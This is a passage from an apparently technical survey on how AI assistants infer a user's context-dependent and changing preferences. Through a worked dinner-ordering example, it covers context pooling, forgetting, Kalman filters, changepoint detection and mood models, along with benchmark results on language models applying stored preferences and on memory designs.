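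If contexts are too narrow, the assistant has too little evidence about each one. Suppose it divides Ana's twelve dinners with friends by restaurant, with two dinners at each of six. Each estimate is then 4.7 instead of 6.75, although every dinner supported the same conclusion. Without pooling, narrow contexts also produce false patterns. Suppose Ana orders a burger on 27% of evenings, regardless of where she is or who she is with. If the assistant keeps twenty contexts with three dinners in each, there is about a one in three chance that she ordered a burger at all three dinners in at least one context.

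Contexts that are too coarse hide differences in preferences. If the assistant treats weekends as a single context, it may combine dinners with friends, where Ana rates rich food 8, and an equal number of lunches at her parents' house, where she rates it 2. It will then estimate her rating as 5, which is wrong for both. As with the morning coffee and evening beer, more data won't correct this.

An assistant can also choose a context of the right size but base it on the wrong feature. If Ana has so far seen her friends only on Fridays, "Friday" and "with friends" explain her past orders equally well. The two explanations predict different orders when a friend visits on a Tuesday or Ana eats alone on a Friday, so one such evening is more informative than another dozen ordinary Fridays. Until one happens, the assistant should keep both explanations open or ask her.

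*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's stable traits from the current episode, so it doesn't need a list of contexts. The system starts with the person's past choices between pairs of chatbot answers. It converts the likely reason for each choice into a string of numbers, then replaces that string with the closest match from a set of traits learned from many people. A liking for brief answers at work and a liking for direct advice when shopping might become the same trait. The system then combines the person's traits with the current conversation to predict what the person will want in that conversation.

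The gains were modest. With the method's predictions, an AI judge picked the answer a person had preferred 59% of the time on one dataset, compared with 56% when it knew nothing about the person. These results are for people the method had not seen in training. On another dataset the figures were 66% and 64%, a difference within the margin of error. The method was more useful when the current conversation was unlike the person's earlier ones. Its accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, while two methods that describe users in words lost 14 and 18. However, a learned trait has no label that Ana could read and correct, as she could with a note such as "likes rich food with friends".

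### Whether language models notice the situation

A language model with a memory usually receives its notes about the user as text and has to work out which ones apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's stored preference and request are the same in both situations, and the preference is still true in both, but it should guide the answer in only one.

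In one pair of situations, the user thinks food is a waste of an order unless it's mouth-numbingly hot, and asks, "What should I order?" In the first, the user is choosing their own dinner at a noodle place. In the second, they are sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The model has to infer that the companion can't handle spicy food, because neither situation specifies whether to follow the preference.

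The pairs cover 45 preferences about food, films, activities, purchases, routines and social life. The largest group, with 296 pairs, changes whom the choice is for. Other groups change the user's companions, role, time, resources, physical or emotional state, or the occasion. The pairs cover the first three effects of a situation well, but no category isolates choices a person makes only because others are watching.

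Lu and colleagues tested eight models in two ways. In the selection test, the model chose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference, one departed from it and acknowledged this, one departed from it without comment, and one was off topic. In the writing test, the model wrote its own answers. To succeed on a pair, it had to use the preference in the right situation, leave it out in the other, and give suitable advice in both. All figures in the table are percentages of pairs.

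| Model | Selected the right reply both times | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote the right answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
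| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

The writing results leave out pairs in which a model hedged by offering one suggestion for each possibility. The two tests also have different scoring rules, so the gap between their results isn't an exact measure. But the models could often recognise a suitable answer that they didn't write. Even on pairs where a model had selected the right reply both times, it used the preference in both of its written answers 72% to 92% of the time.

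The selection scores probably overstate how well the models use stored preferences. When the researchers removed those preferences from the input, five models still chose the preference-based reply 30% to 40% of the time where it was appropriate and only 2% to 3% where it wasn't. That gap is more than half the size of the same models' gap with the preferences included, so the models could infer much of the answer from the situation and the wording of the replies.

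Shortening the list of stored preferences from sixteen to five didn't solve the problem. A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true but not applicable, had mixed effects. In the selection test, it cut Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%, but also cut its appropriate use from 76% to 68%. In the writing test, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 18% to 27%, while Kimi K3's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell slightly.

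Checking separately whether a preference applies may be more promising. Lu and colleagues asked a model whether each preference was relevant to the request and whether it applied in the situation. The model judged the preference relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, so relevance alone is a poor guide to whether a preference applies. It judged that the preference applied in 88% of the situations where it should and 25% of those where it shouldn't. An assistant could make this judgment before it starts to write, although the researchers haven't yet tested whether its responses would follow that judgment.

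The coffee example shows both the failure and how hard it is to score. According to the stored preference, the user won't drink coffee unless it is single-origin and poured by hand. The user is now at a counter in a market and wants advice on what to get. In one situation, the user's prepaid wristband has enough credit for anything, and in the other it covers only the self-serve urn. When selecting replies, Claude Opus 5 chose the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the house drip coffee in the second. When writing its own answer to the second, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested buying food instead and walking to a better coffee shop later.

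The model that judged the answers marked this one as a failure. The advice does overlook the budget, since nothing suggests that the credit would cover food. However, someone this particular about coffee might prefer none to a cup from an urn. The benchmark assumes an answer to that question, although the stored preference isn't enough to determine one.

The same doubt applies more widely because GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, checked them and judged the written answers. Two people reviewed 200 pairs, but the researchers had already revised 107 of them, and the eight models were tested on the original versions. Both reviewers agreed with the intended labels for all 93 unrevised pairs and 87 of the revised ones. In 16 revised pairs, they thought the preference applied in the opposite situation. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on the written answers,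 and its count of answers that used the preference includes those that used it only implicitly. The exact success rates are therefore uncertain, though only a very unreliable judge would produce the whole pattern.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 756 histories of conversations with simulated users whose preferences depended on context. One simulated researcher, for example, wanted to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The models had to infer which preference applied to a new request. None identified more than 65% of what the user wanted, and at least half of what each model inferred was wrong or irrelevant. Scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points when the models received only the conversations from the relevant context, so much of the difficulty was in finding those conversations.

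*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply users' style preferences, such as jokes, emojis and nicknames, in formal messages to people like tax officials and loan officers. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 41%. All ten models could recall every preference, so memory wasn't the problem. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's figure to 13% and barely reduced its use of suitable ones. Stricter instructions worked much less well in PairPref. One likely reason is that it is widely understood that jokes don't belong in a message to a tax official, whereas a model has to work out what a companion's hiccups imply.

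### The cost of knowing who is there

To use "with friends" as a context, the assistant has to find out when Ana is with friends. It could listen for voices, look through a camera, or read her calendar and messages. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when an assistant designed for one person involves others. It identified 118 risks, and for 94 of them, the study that reported the risk had its own evidence.

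Some of these risks fall on people who never chose to use the assistant. Meeting recorders capture everyone in the room, and wearable devices pick up conversations nearby. Ana may have agreed to let the assistant use a microphone to identify the people she is eating with, but her friends haven't. If the assistant reads her messages instead, it doesn't need to record the conversation at the table, but it still gets information about the people who wrote to her.

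Listening can also lead the assistant to learn the wrong things about Ana. Chen and colleagues describe assistants that mistook a nearby speaker for the user and let that person's words alter a request. Other assistants, in homes and shared cars, applied one person's history to someone else. If a friend at the table says "I could eat a burger every night", an assistant that confuses their voices may record this as Ana's preference.

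Who is present should also affect what the assistant says aloud. Some of the studies found that models revealed more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one ones. If Ana ordered the burger so that nobody would think she was dieting, reminding her of her health goal in front of everyone could give them that impression. Even an assistant that never speaks may hold more information about her than she intended to share. Zhang and colleagues warn that the traits their method learns could encode someone's political beliefs, health or income even if the person never disclosed them.

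To choose dinner, the assistant only needs to know that Ana is with friends, not who they are or what they are saying. She could tap "with friends" when she opens the menu, which is cheaper and more private than using a microphone. But she will sometimes forget, and the assistant will have to guess.

A calendar entry that reads "dinner with Sam" could mean a friend, a client or a first date. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that Sam is a friend, and expects Ana to rate rich food 6.75 with friends and 3 otherwise. It can weight the two estimates by their probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 6.75 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.6. That is safer than treating the guess as a fact, but wrong guesses also affect later estimates. If Ana was alone at three of the twelve dinners stored under "with friends", and rated rich food 3 on those evenings, the estimate for dinners with friends falls from 6.75 to 5.8. The assistant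 should therefore record whether each label was supplied by Ana or guessed, and give guessed labels less weight.

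## Statistical rules for telling a real change from a passing one

Suppose Ana, who usually orders salads, eats alone on three ordinary evenings in a row and orders a burger each time. Dining companions can't have influenced her choice. Her tastes may have changed, or she may be having a bad week and will want salads again on Monday. Her orders look the same in both cases, so the assistant needs a rule for how far to revise its belief about her tastes.

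The faster a rule adapts to real change, the more it also reacts to noise. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) prove a version of this tradeoff for systems that learn by trying out options. They show that no fixed rate of experimentation works well both when preferences are stable and when they shift.

Plain updating is at one extreme because it never discounts old evidence. If Ana had ordered 100 salads before her tastes changed, she would have to order 102 burgers before the assistant switched.

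### Forgetting old evidence

The simplest remedy is exponential forgetting, which reduces the weight of old evidence each time new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that Ana puts health first. Odds of 4 to 1 give log-odds of 1.386. With β = 1, each salad adds 1 and each burger subtracts 1. Forgetting multiplies the old total by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new evidence:

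New log-odds = factor × old log-odds + evidence from tonight's dinner

With a factor of 0.9, all past dinners together count for at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 new ones. After 100 salads, seven burgers are enough to make the assistant switch.

However, a bad week can still mislead an assistant that uses forgetting. Starting from 1.386, the log-odds fall to 0.248, −0.777 and −1.699 over three burgers. The last value is a probability of 0.155 that Ana puts health first, compared with 0.166 under plain updating. The probability falls further with forgetting because the rule also discounts the assistant's initial confidence that she puts health first, which was the only thing favouring the salad. If a designer instead lets the evidence fade but keeps the initial 80% at full weight, the probability is 0.210 and the assistant still orders a burger.

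The table shows the trade-off when Ana puts health first and orders a burger on 27% of evenings. The last column gives the typical number of dinners the assistant needs to catch up if she starts putting taste first.

| Forgetting factor | Evenings on which the assistant has the wrong belief while her tastes are stable | Dinners needed after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 2% | 7 |
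| 0.98 | almost none | 35 |

With a factor of 0.5, the latest dinner outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the assistant just copies Ana's last order.

Real film ratings provide some evidence against forgetting. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed more than 100 million ratings by about half a million Netflix customers. Koren tried various rates of exponential decay and found that predictions improved as the decay got weaker and were best with none, even though customers' tastes changed over the years. Much of an old preference survives, so discounting old ratings removed more information than noise. But old ratings also helped the system learn which films appeal to the same people. An assistant with one user doesn't get this benefit, so the result may overstate the case against forgetting for Ana.

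Forgetting also usually applies to everything at once, while real changes are often partial. If Ana stops liking salads, the assistant shouldn't become less sure of her budget. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy built a system that chooses which language model's answer to show a user and forgets selectively. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the system lowers its confidence in the features involved and leaves the others unchanged.

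One test of selective forgetting used ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, with simulated changes in some people's preferences. The method scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate, and it did almost no harm when preferences were stable. The test favours selective forgetting in one respect, because the simulated changes were partial. The system also restored some uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so one instance of this is weak evidence that someone's tastes have changed.

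### Predicting and then correcting

A state-space filter treats a person's preference as a hidden quantity that can change between observations. It predicts the current preference, allowing for change since the last observation, and then corrects that prediction using the new observation.

The simplest case is the Kalman filter, which suits ratings better than choices. Suppose Ana rates one meal a week, and the assistant tracks how much she likes rich food on a scale from 0 to 10. It stores an estimate and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Each rating then leads to four calculations:

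Predicted variance = old variance + Q

Gain = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + R)

New estimate = old estimate + gain × (rating − old estimate)

New variance = (1 − gain) × predicted variance

Q is the variance of the weekly change in her taste, and R is the variance of the noise in a single rating. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) writes the gain in terms of precision (1 divided by the variance), which makes the gain the new observation's share of the total precision.

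Suppose the old estimate is 3, its variance is 1, Q = 0.25 and R = 4. The gain is then 1.25 ÷ 5.25 = 0.24, so a rating of 8 raises the estimate to 4.2. If Ana keeps rating a meal every week, the gain settles at about 0.22. From then on, the filter is the same as exponential forgetting with a factor of 0.78.

The filter differs from simple forgetting when ratings come at irregular intervals. If Ana is away for ten weeks, her taste has had ten weeks to change, so the assistant adds 10 × Q to the variance. The gain for her next rating rises to 0.46, then falls again as more ratings arrive.

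For Ana's two hypotheses, the prediction step moves some probability from each to the other. If there is a 5% chance that she changes between one dinner and the next:

Predicted P(health first) = 0.95 × old P(health first) + 0.05 × old P(taste first)

Bayes' rule then corrects this prediction. After three burgers, the probability of health first is 0.170, almost the same as with plain updating. The prediction step matters more after a long record, because it stops the assistant from ever becoming certain. Even after 100 salads, three burgers reduce the probability to 0.32. If the assumed chance of change is 1%, it takes four burgers to bring the probability below one half.

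These filters usually assume that the noise in one observation is unrelated to the noise in the next. A bad week breaks that assumption because the same tiredness affects every dinner. The Kalman filter also assumes gradual change. If Ana's ratings jump from 3 to 8 after the filter's gain has settled, three ratings of 8 raise the estimate only to 5.6, whether the change is lasting or due to a bad week.

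### Looking for the moment of change

Some changes are abrupt, such as when someone becomes a vegetarian. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, assume that the data fall into separate runs, with a sudden change between one run and the next. Their method keeps a probability for every possible length of the current run, meaning the number of observations since the last change. When a new observation arrives, each run either continues or ends:

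P(run continues, all data) = P(old run length, earlier data) × π × (1 − H)

P(run ends, all data) = the sum, over every old run length, of P(old run length, earlier data) × π × H

Here π is the probability of the new observation given a run of that length, and H is the hazard, the chance that a run ends at any given step. If a change is equally likely at every step and runs last λ observations on average, H = 1 ÷ λ. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the new run-length probabilities. To forecast the next observation, the method averages the forecasts from all possible run lengths, weighting each forecast by the probability of its run length.

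Suppose the assistant tracks how often Ana orders burgers, and at the start of a run it considers every rate equally likely. After n dinners in the run, b of them burgers, the probability that the next is a burger is (b + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ana has ordered 20 salads in a row, and H is 1/50. The table compares two explanations for the burgers she orders next. Either the old run is still going, or a new run began just before the first burger.

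| Burgers | Their probability if the old run continues | Their probability in a new run | Probability of the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/22 | 1/2 | 18% |
| Two | 1/253 | 1/3 | 63% |
| Three | 1/2,024 | 1/4 | 91% |

The full method also considers changes at other times, but the pattern is similar. One burger after 20 salads is probably a blip, while three are strong evidence that something has changed.

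The change may still be just a bad week. Adams and MacKay assume that observations within a run are independent of each other and that a new run is unrelated to the old one. Once the assistant concludes that a new run has begun, it forecasts another burger with 80% probability, based on three dinners. When Ana recovers and orders salads again, the assistant has to detect a second change and relearn her old preference from scratch, because the model can't represent a return to an earlier habit.

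The assumptions better fit the paper's own examples, which include measurements of the rock around a drilled well, where one layer ends and another begins, and the dates of deadly coal mine explosions between 1851 and 1962.

### Separating a trait from a mood

The fourth rule gives the assistant a way to represent a bad week. It splits behaviour into a stable trait and a temporary state, and infers both from the same choices. In Koren's model, a customer's taste on a given day has three parts:

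Taste on day t = stable part + slow drift + deviation for that day only

Koren added the daily deviation after noticing that the ratings a customer gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value. The customer may have been in a certain mood that day, one rating may have influenced the next, or another member of the household may have been using the account.

A simpler version of the model shows how much each part contributes. It ignores individual taste in films and covers only how generously each customer rates them. The error is the root mean squared error, in stars.

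| What the model allows for | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No change over time | 0.9799 |
| Changes in each film's popularity | 0.9771 |
| The above and slow drift in each customer's ratings | 0.9731 |
| The above and deviations on single days | 0.9605 |

Modeling daily deviations reduced the error about three times as much as modeling slow drift did. Koren attributes this to a cleaner estimate of what persists once passing effects are isolated. Some of the gain may come from test ratings made on the same day as earlier ratings by the same customer, because the model had already estimated that day's deviation. Allowing for change over time also improved the full model, which includes individual taste. A version with 10 hidden features per film was more accurate than a standard model with 200 features and no allowance for time.

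For Ana, suppose there is a 30% chance that she is in a tired mood, in which anyone would pick the burger 90% of the time, whatever they value. Otherwise she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If her mood on each night is independent of the others, the probability of a burger on any night is:

- if she puts health first, 0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.458
- if she puts taste first, 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.782

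Each burger therefore divides the odds that health comes first by 0.782 ÷ 0.458 = 1.706, instead of by 2.718. Three burgers divide them by 1.706³ = 4.96, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 0.806 to 1, a probability of 0.446.

Now suppose a single mood covers all three nights. The assistant has to calculate the probability of three burgers within each mood before averaging over the moods:

- if she puts health first, 0.7 × 0.269³ + 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.232
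- if she puts taste first, 0.7 × 0.731³ + 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.492

The three burgers together now divide the odds by only 2.12. The odds become 1.89 to 1, a probability of 0.654, so the assistant still believes that Ana probably puts health first. It also becomes 77% sure that she has been tired.

| Rule | One burger | Two burgers | Three burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 0.595 | 0.351 | 0.166 |
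| Forgetting, with a factor of 0.9 | 0.562 | 0.315 | 0.155 |
| Filter, with a 5% chance of change between dinners | 0.595 | 0.342 | 0.170 |
| Separate mood each night | 0.701 | 0.579 | 0.446 |
| One mood for all three nights | 0.701 | 0.656 | 0.654 |

Correlated choices provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If one mood lasts all three nights, choosing a burger every night shifts the belief less than a single burger does under plain updating. Similarly, if every pair of n ratings has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ratings. With ρ = 0.5, three ratings are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of ratings is worth more than 2.

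The spacing of the evidence therefore matters. If Ana's moods last about a week, burgers on three consecutive nights leave the belief at 0.654, but burgers in three different weeks bring it down to 0.446. An assistant that stores only a count of burgers can't tell the two cases apart, so it should also store the dates.

*PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers, uses a cruder safeguard. It limits how much any topic's weight can change in one daily round, so an afternoon of reading about a single subject can't transform the user's profile. An emerging interest stays at the status "observing" until there is enough evidence to move it to "shifting".

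The mood model's result depends on the assumed numbers. If the chance of a tired mood were 10% instead of 30%, a single mood covering all three nights would leave the probability of health first at 0.460, and the assistant would switch to burgers. The model can also treat a real change as a mood. If the same mood is still in force on the fourth night, a fourth burger slightly raises the probability of health first, to 0.669, because four burgers in a row fit tiredness even better than they fit taste first. The designer has to let moods end, because a mood that lasts as long as the record is indistinguishable from a change in taste, just as Agarwal and colleagues couldn't tell impulse from lasting value when both faded at the same rate.

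### Choosing how fast to adapt

All four rules need a number for how quickly preferences change or moods pass, and the designer rarely knows it. The designer can test candidate numbers on held-out data. The assistant replays Ana's past orders, predicts each dinner from the earlier ones, and keeps the number that gave her actual choices the highest probability. The test dinners must come after the ones used to make the prediction, as they did in Koren's study. Otherwise the assistant would be filling in gaps in the record, which is easier than forecasting.

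Koren used this kind of test to set the shape of the slow drift. The model measures drift from the average date of a customer's ratings, and it worked best when the drift grew in proportion to the number of days from that date raised to the power 0.4. At four times the distance from the average date, the drift is therefore only about 1.7 times as large. The fitted drift changes fastest around the average date and more slowly towards both ends of the record.

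One person's record may be too short for this test. If Ana's tastes have changed once in a year, the assistant has only one example for estimating how often they change. A hierarchical prior adds data from other people's histories, as partial pooling adds data from other contexts. Suppose people's tastes change on average once every 50 dinners, and the designer gives this average the weight of 100 dinners, or two changes. If Ana's tastes have changed once in 20 dinners, the rate from her record alone is 5%. The pooled estimate is (2 + 1) ÷ (100 + 20) = 2.5%, and it moves towards her own rate as her record grows.

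It also matters whether a system discounts old evidence by the order or by the day. Many systems discount it a little with every click or order, but people's tastes change over days and months. Suppose Ana uses the app to order snacks 20 times in one busy week. If each order multiplies the weight of older evidence by 0.9, that evidence keeps only 12% of its weight. If the weight instead halves every 60 days, the evidence keeps 92% after that week. The opposite happens if she doesn't use the app for three months. Discounting by the order leaves the estimate of her tastes as certain as before, while discounting by the day cuts the old evidence to 35% of its weight.

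Koren used elapsed days in a second model, which predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of similar films. The influence of an earlier rating is multiplied by exp(−rate × days), with a separate decay rate learned for each customer. Along with the other allowances for time, this cut the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. The model kept all the old ratings, so if someone rated two films alike in the same week, it could still learn that the films were related, however long ago that week was.

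Different habits may also need memories of different lengths. Someone might check a bank balance every day but pay rent once a month, and a memory short enough for the first habit would lose the second. Petit and Chêne (2025), in *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces*, describe a program that learns a user's usual paths through menus and keeps a separate memory for each estimate, which adjusts to how often the relevant situation comes up. They have tested it only in simulation.

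Theory gives a rough guide to the best speed. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, study a system that summarises product reviews and learns from a user's feedback which aspects of a product matter to that user. They prove an upper limit on how much worse the system's estimates do than the user's true preferences, measured on the feedback it receives. With a constant learning rate η, the main terms have this form:

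Limit = (a + b × total drift) ÷ η + c × η × number of rounds

Here a, b and c are constants. The first term is the loss from adapting too slowly, and the second is the loss from following noise. The value of η that minimises their sum is proportional to √((a + b × total drift) ÷ number of rounds), so the more a user's preferences drift, the faster the system should learn. To use this formula, though, the system would have to estimate the total drift.

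### How much people's preferences drift

Several recent studies have tried to measure drift in real behaviour. *SIFT* (Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the search filters that Airbnb guests used in two separate years, matched by season so that differences between summer and winter trips didn't look like drift. For 60–65% of guests, the most-used filter was different in the second year. On average, only 2.65 of a guest's top five filters were the same in both years.

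These figures probably overstate how much guests' values changed. Some guests started asking for more bedrooms, which suggests a larger party. Others went from not using the crib filter at all one year to using it more than any other the next. Their circumstances had changed, and a system that recorded who was travelling could predict much of this without assuming that their values had drifted. The study still shows that the filter someone used most last year is often a poor guide to what they need now.

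Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, reports even more change among 99,355 people who reviewed electronics and clothing on Amazon. Bae compared the product categories each person reviewed from one month to the next, on a scale where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap. The average was 0.795, and 92% of the items in a typical month were new to the person. Bae concludes that changing preferences are the norm.

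The data don't support that conclusion, because someone with constant preferences could produce the same figures. For example, a shopper who buys one item a month, chosen at random from the same ten categories, will buy from different categories in consecutive months nine times out of ten. This shopper would average 0.9 on Bae's scale without any change in taste. People also rarely buy the same laptop twice, so we should expect a high share of new items.

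Bae's system summarises each month of a person's history and tries to predict where their tastes are heading. It did about as well as the best existing method, scoring 0.0643 against 0.0641 on a measure of how near the top it ranked the right product. Removing the division into months lowered the score by only 1.6%, and removing the part of the training that keeps the direction of change consistent left it almost the same, at 0.0644. The system beat the existing method among the quarter of people whose tastes drifted most and the quarter whose tastes drifted least, but did worse than it among the half in between. If the system's advantage came from tracking drift, that advantage should have grown steadily with the amount of drift.

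*LATTE* (2026) suggests comparing each of a person's reactions with how similar people responded to the same item, then tracking only the difference. This measures change better than raw reactions do, because those vary from month to month partly due to differences in the items. The paper also notes that a plain average of past states can work better than projecting a trend if stable traits outweigh short-term drift.

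An interest looks more stable when a person keeps returning to it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests through records of what real users engaged with online. Users kept returning to 77% of them, and 13% faded. The sample contains only sustained interests, so it probably understates how often interests come and go. The study also describes sudden bursts of activity, which might reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest, and the burst alone isn't enough to tell which.

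### How long systems take to catch up

Roy and colleagues measured the delay in a simulation. Their simulated user gradually shifted interest from one aspect of the products to another, while the system learned from the user's feedback on each summary. Both versions of the system they tested lagged behind the shift. The version that chose review sentences with some randomness eventually moved most of its weight to the new interest. The version that always chose its highest-ranked sentences recovered much less.

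The second version probably got stuck because it kept choosing sentences about the old interest, so the feedback revealed little about the new one. The same could happen to Ana. If the assistant orders her a salad every night and learns only from whether she accepts it, she may eat it to save trouble, and the assistant will take each meal as evidence that she wants salad. A faster learning rate won't help in that case, because the assistant has to give her chances to show that she has changed. Roy and colleagues also ran a study with 61 people, but it tested whether participants found the summaries useful and didn't involve changing preferences.

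Research on robots that help people with a task has studied changes of mind more directly. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) simulated a person who starts cooking one recipe and switches to another partway through, for all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. It compared its method with a predict-and-correct filter that allows for a change of goal at every step.

Their robot tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and infers that the goal has changed when none of the subsets fits a known recipe. It then keeps the actions that would also make sense for a new recipe. For example, chopped vegetables are useful for a stew even if the person started out making a salad. Adams and MacKay's method, by contrast, starts over after every change.

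The new method identified the second recipe sooner than the filter did and wasted fewer steps, even when the simulated person made mistakes 10% of the time. But its robot also chose actions that would lead the person to reveal the new goal, while the filter's robot did not plan its actions that way, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from detecting the change.

Ghose and colleagues also tried both methods on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook started making a berry smoothie, then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender to make a parfait. The new method soon detected the switch, while the filter performed poorly until the last step. A single demonstration by someone who knows how the robot works is weak evidence about ordinary users.

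An earlier experiment, *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), did use ordinary participants. They preferred a robot that reacted to them over one that followed a fixed plan, and preferred robots that predicted their goals over both. They also liked the predictive robots more as they gained experience with them. This supports inferring people's goals in general, but it doesn't show which rule best detects a change.

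In Koren's study, still the strongest test on human data, separating lasting tastes from daily deviations predicted film ratings better than forgetting old evidence did. The study didn't test whether a change in someone's choices reflects a change in what they value. To answer that for a case like Ana's, researchers would need to follow people for months, apply the four rules to the same choices, and ask them which changes were real.

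## How language-model assistants update what they remember

The rules in the previous section store numbers, but an assistant built on a language model usually stores sentences. After Ana's three burgers, it might add "Ana likes burgers" to a list of notes, which the model reads before placing her next order.

That note doesn't record the strength of Ana's preference, because the assistant would write the same sentence after three burgers or three hundred. It doesn't record the scope either, since it omits that Ana was alone and perhaps tired. A year later, the assistant also can't tell whether the note still holds. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute these problems to memory systems that record what a user said or did instead of what it implies about the user now.

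Editing the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ana later says she no longer likes burgers. If the assistant overwrites the old note, it loses the record that her taste changed. If it keeps both notes, they contradict each other and neither is marked as current. Ana might also ask the assistant to stop bringing up burgers even though she still likes them. Her request limits how the assistant may use the note, but the note is still true.

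One remedy is to store the change itself. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory that records the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and when it took effect. In its example, someone who likes quick workouts alone joins a hiking group and comes to prefer long outings with other people. A later request for weekend ideas may not resemble the message about the hiking group, so a search for similar text could return only the outdated preference if the memory didn't link it to the new one.

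This memory did well on PersonaMem, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. With the larger of two models and the shorter histories, it answered 69% correctly, compared with 64% for the best rival. But on questions about how a user's preferences had evolved, it scored 62%, compared with 65% for one rival. Recording changes seems to have helped mostly with other questions, such as those that required applying a preference in a new situation.

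### Several explanations at once

A list of notes commits the assistant to one interpretation of each event. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps five competing interpretations and gives each a weight. Each is a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "prefers concise implementation details". The system learns when a user picks one of several answers from a chatbot.

At the start of a session, HyperTrace retrieves the five stored hypotheses closest to the user's first message, and a language model decides whether to reuse or replace each one. After each choice the user makes, the system checks whether it reveals a preference and skips it if not, as is usual with greetings and typos. Otherwise, the language model revises or replaces the hypotheses to fit the choice, then scores how well each available answer would suit a user who fitted each hypothesis. The scores serve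 as utilities in the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. HyperTrace then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the user's actual choice under that hypothesis, as in Bayes' rule. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system drops weak ones, merges near-duplicates and adds new ones about matters the others don't cover.

Rewriting the hypotheses can add explanations that a fixed list would miss. If Ana orders whatever is on special, the model can propose that explanation even though no designer thought of it. However, HyperTrace may rewrite a hypothesis to fit a choice and then raise its score for predicting the same choice. This counts some evidence twice and favours explanations tailored to the latest event.

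At the end of the session, HyperTrace blends the final weights into long-term memory:

New stored weight = (1 − α) × old stored weight + α × final session weight

α = (1 − exp(−n)) × √(1 − H)

Here n is the number of informative choices in the session, and H is the entropy of the final weights, scaled from 0 (one hypothesis has all the weight) to 1 (all hypotheses are equally likely). A session therefore counts for more if it contained several informative choices and ended with most of the weight on one hypothesis.

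Suppose Ana's three burgers all come in one session, and the assistant has only its two usual hypotheses. It starts the session with the stored probability of 0.80 that she puts health first, and ends at 0.166. With n = 3 and H = 0.649, the session's weight α is 0.950 × 0.593 = 0.563. The new stored probability is therefore 0.437 × 0.80 + 0.563 × 0.166 = 0.443. This preserves much of the old belief, but is slightly too low for the assistant to keep ordering salad.

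The formula behaves strangely when the burgers are spread across sessions. After a session with a single burger, Ana's probability is 0.595, so close to even that α is only 0.10 and the stored belief falls to just 0.779. Three such sessions take it to 0.754. No number of them could take it below 0.731, because at that value one burger brings the session's belief to exactly one half, where H is 1 and α is 0.

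This is backwards, because burgers in separate weeks are better evidence of a lasting change than burgers on consecutive nights. Starting each session from even odds would remove the floor at 0.731, but three burgers in one session would still take the stored belief to 0.19, compared with 0.49 for three in separate sessions. The effect may be milder in the full system, which can also rewrite its hypotheses and usually sees several choices per session. A designer who used the formula for dinners would still need to change it.

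Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries chose between chatbot answers. They sampled 50 people with more than 20 turns each and measured how often the system correctly predicted a person's choice after the first 20 turns. The table includes versions of HyperTrace with one part removed.

| Version | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Full HyperTrace | 61% |
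| No topic labels on stored hypotheses | 56% |
| Only the five current hypotheses, with no long-term store | 55% |
| Session weights copied into memory without blending | 55% |
| No skipping of uninformative turns | 51% |
| Best rival, a running list of up to ten notes | 54% |

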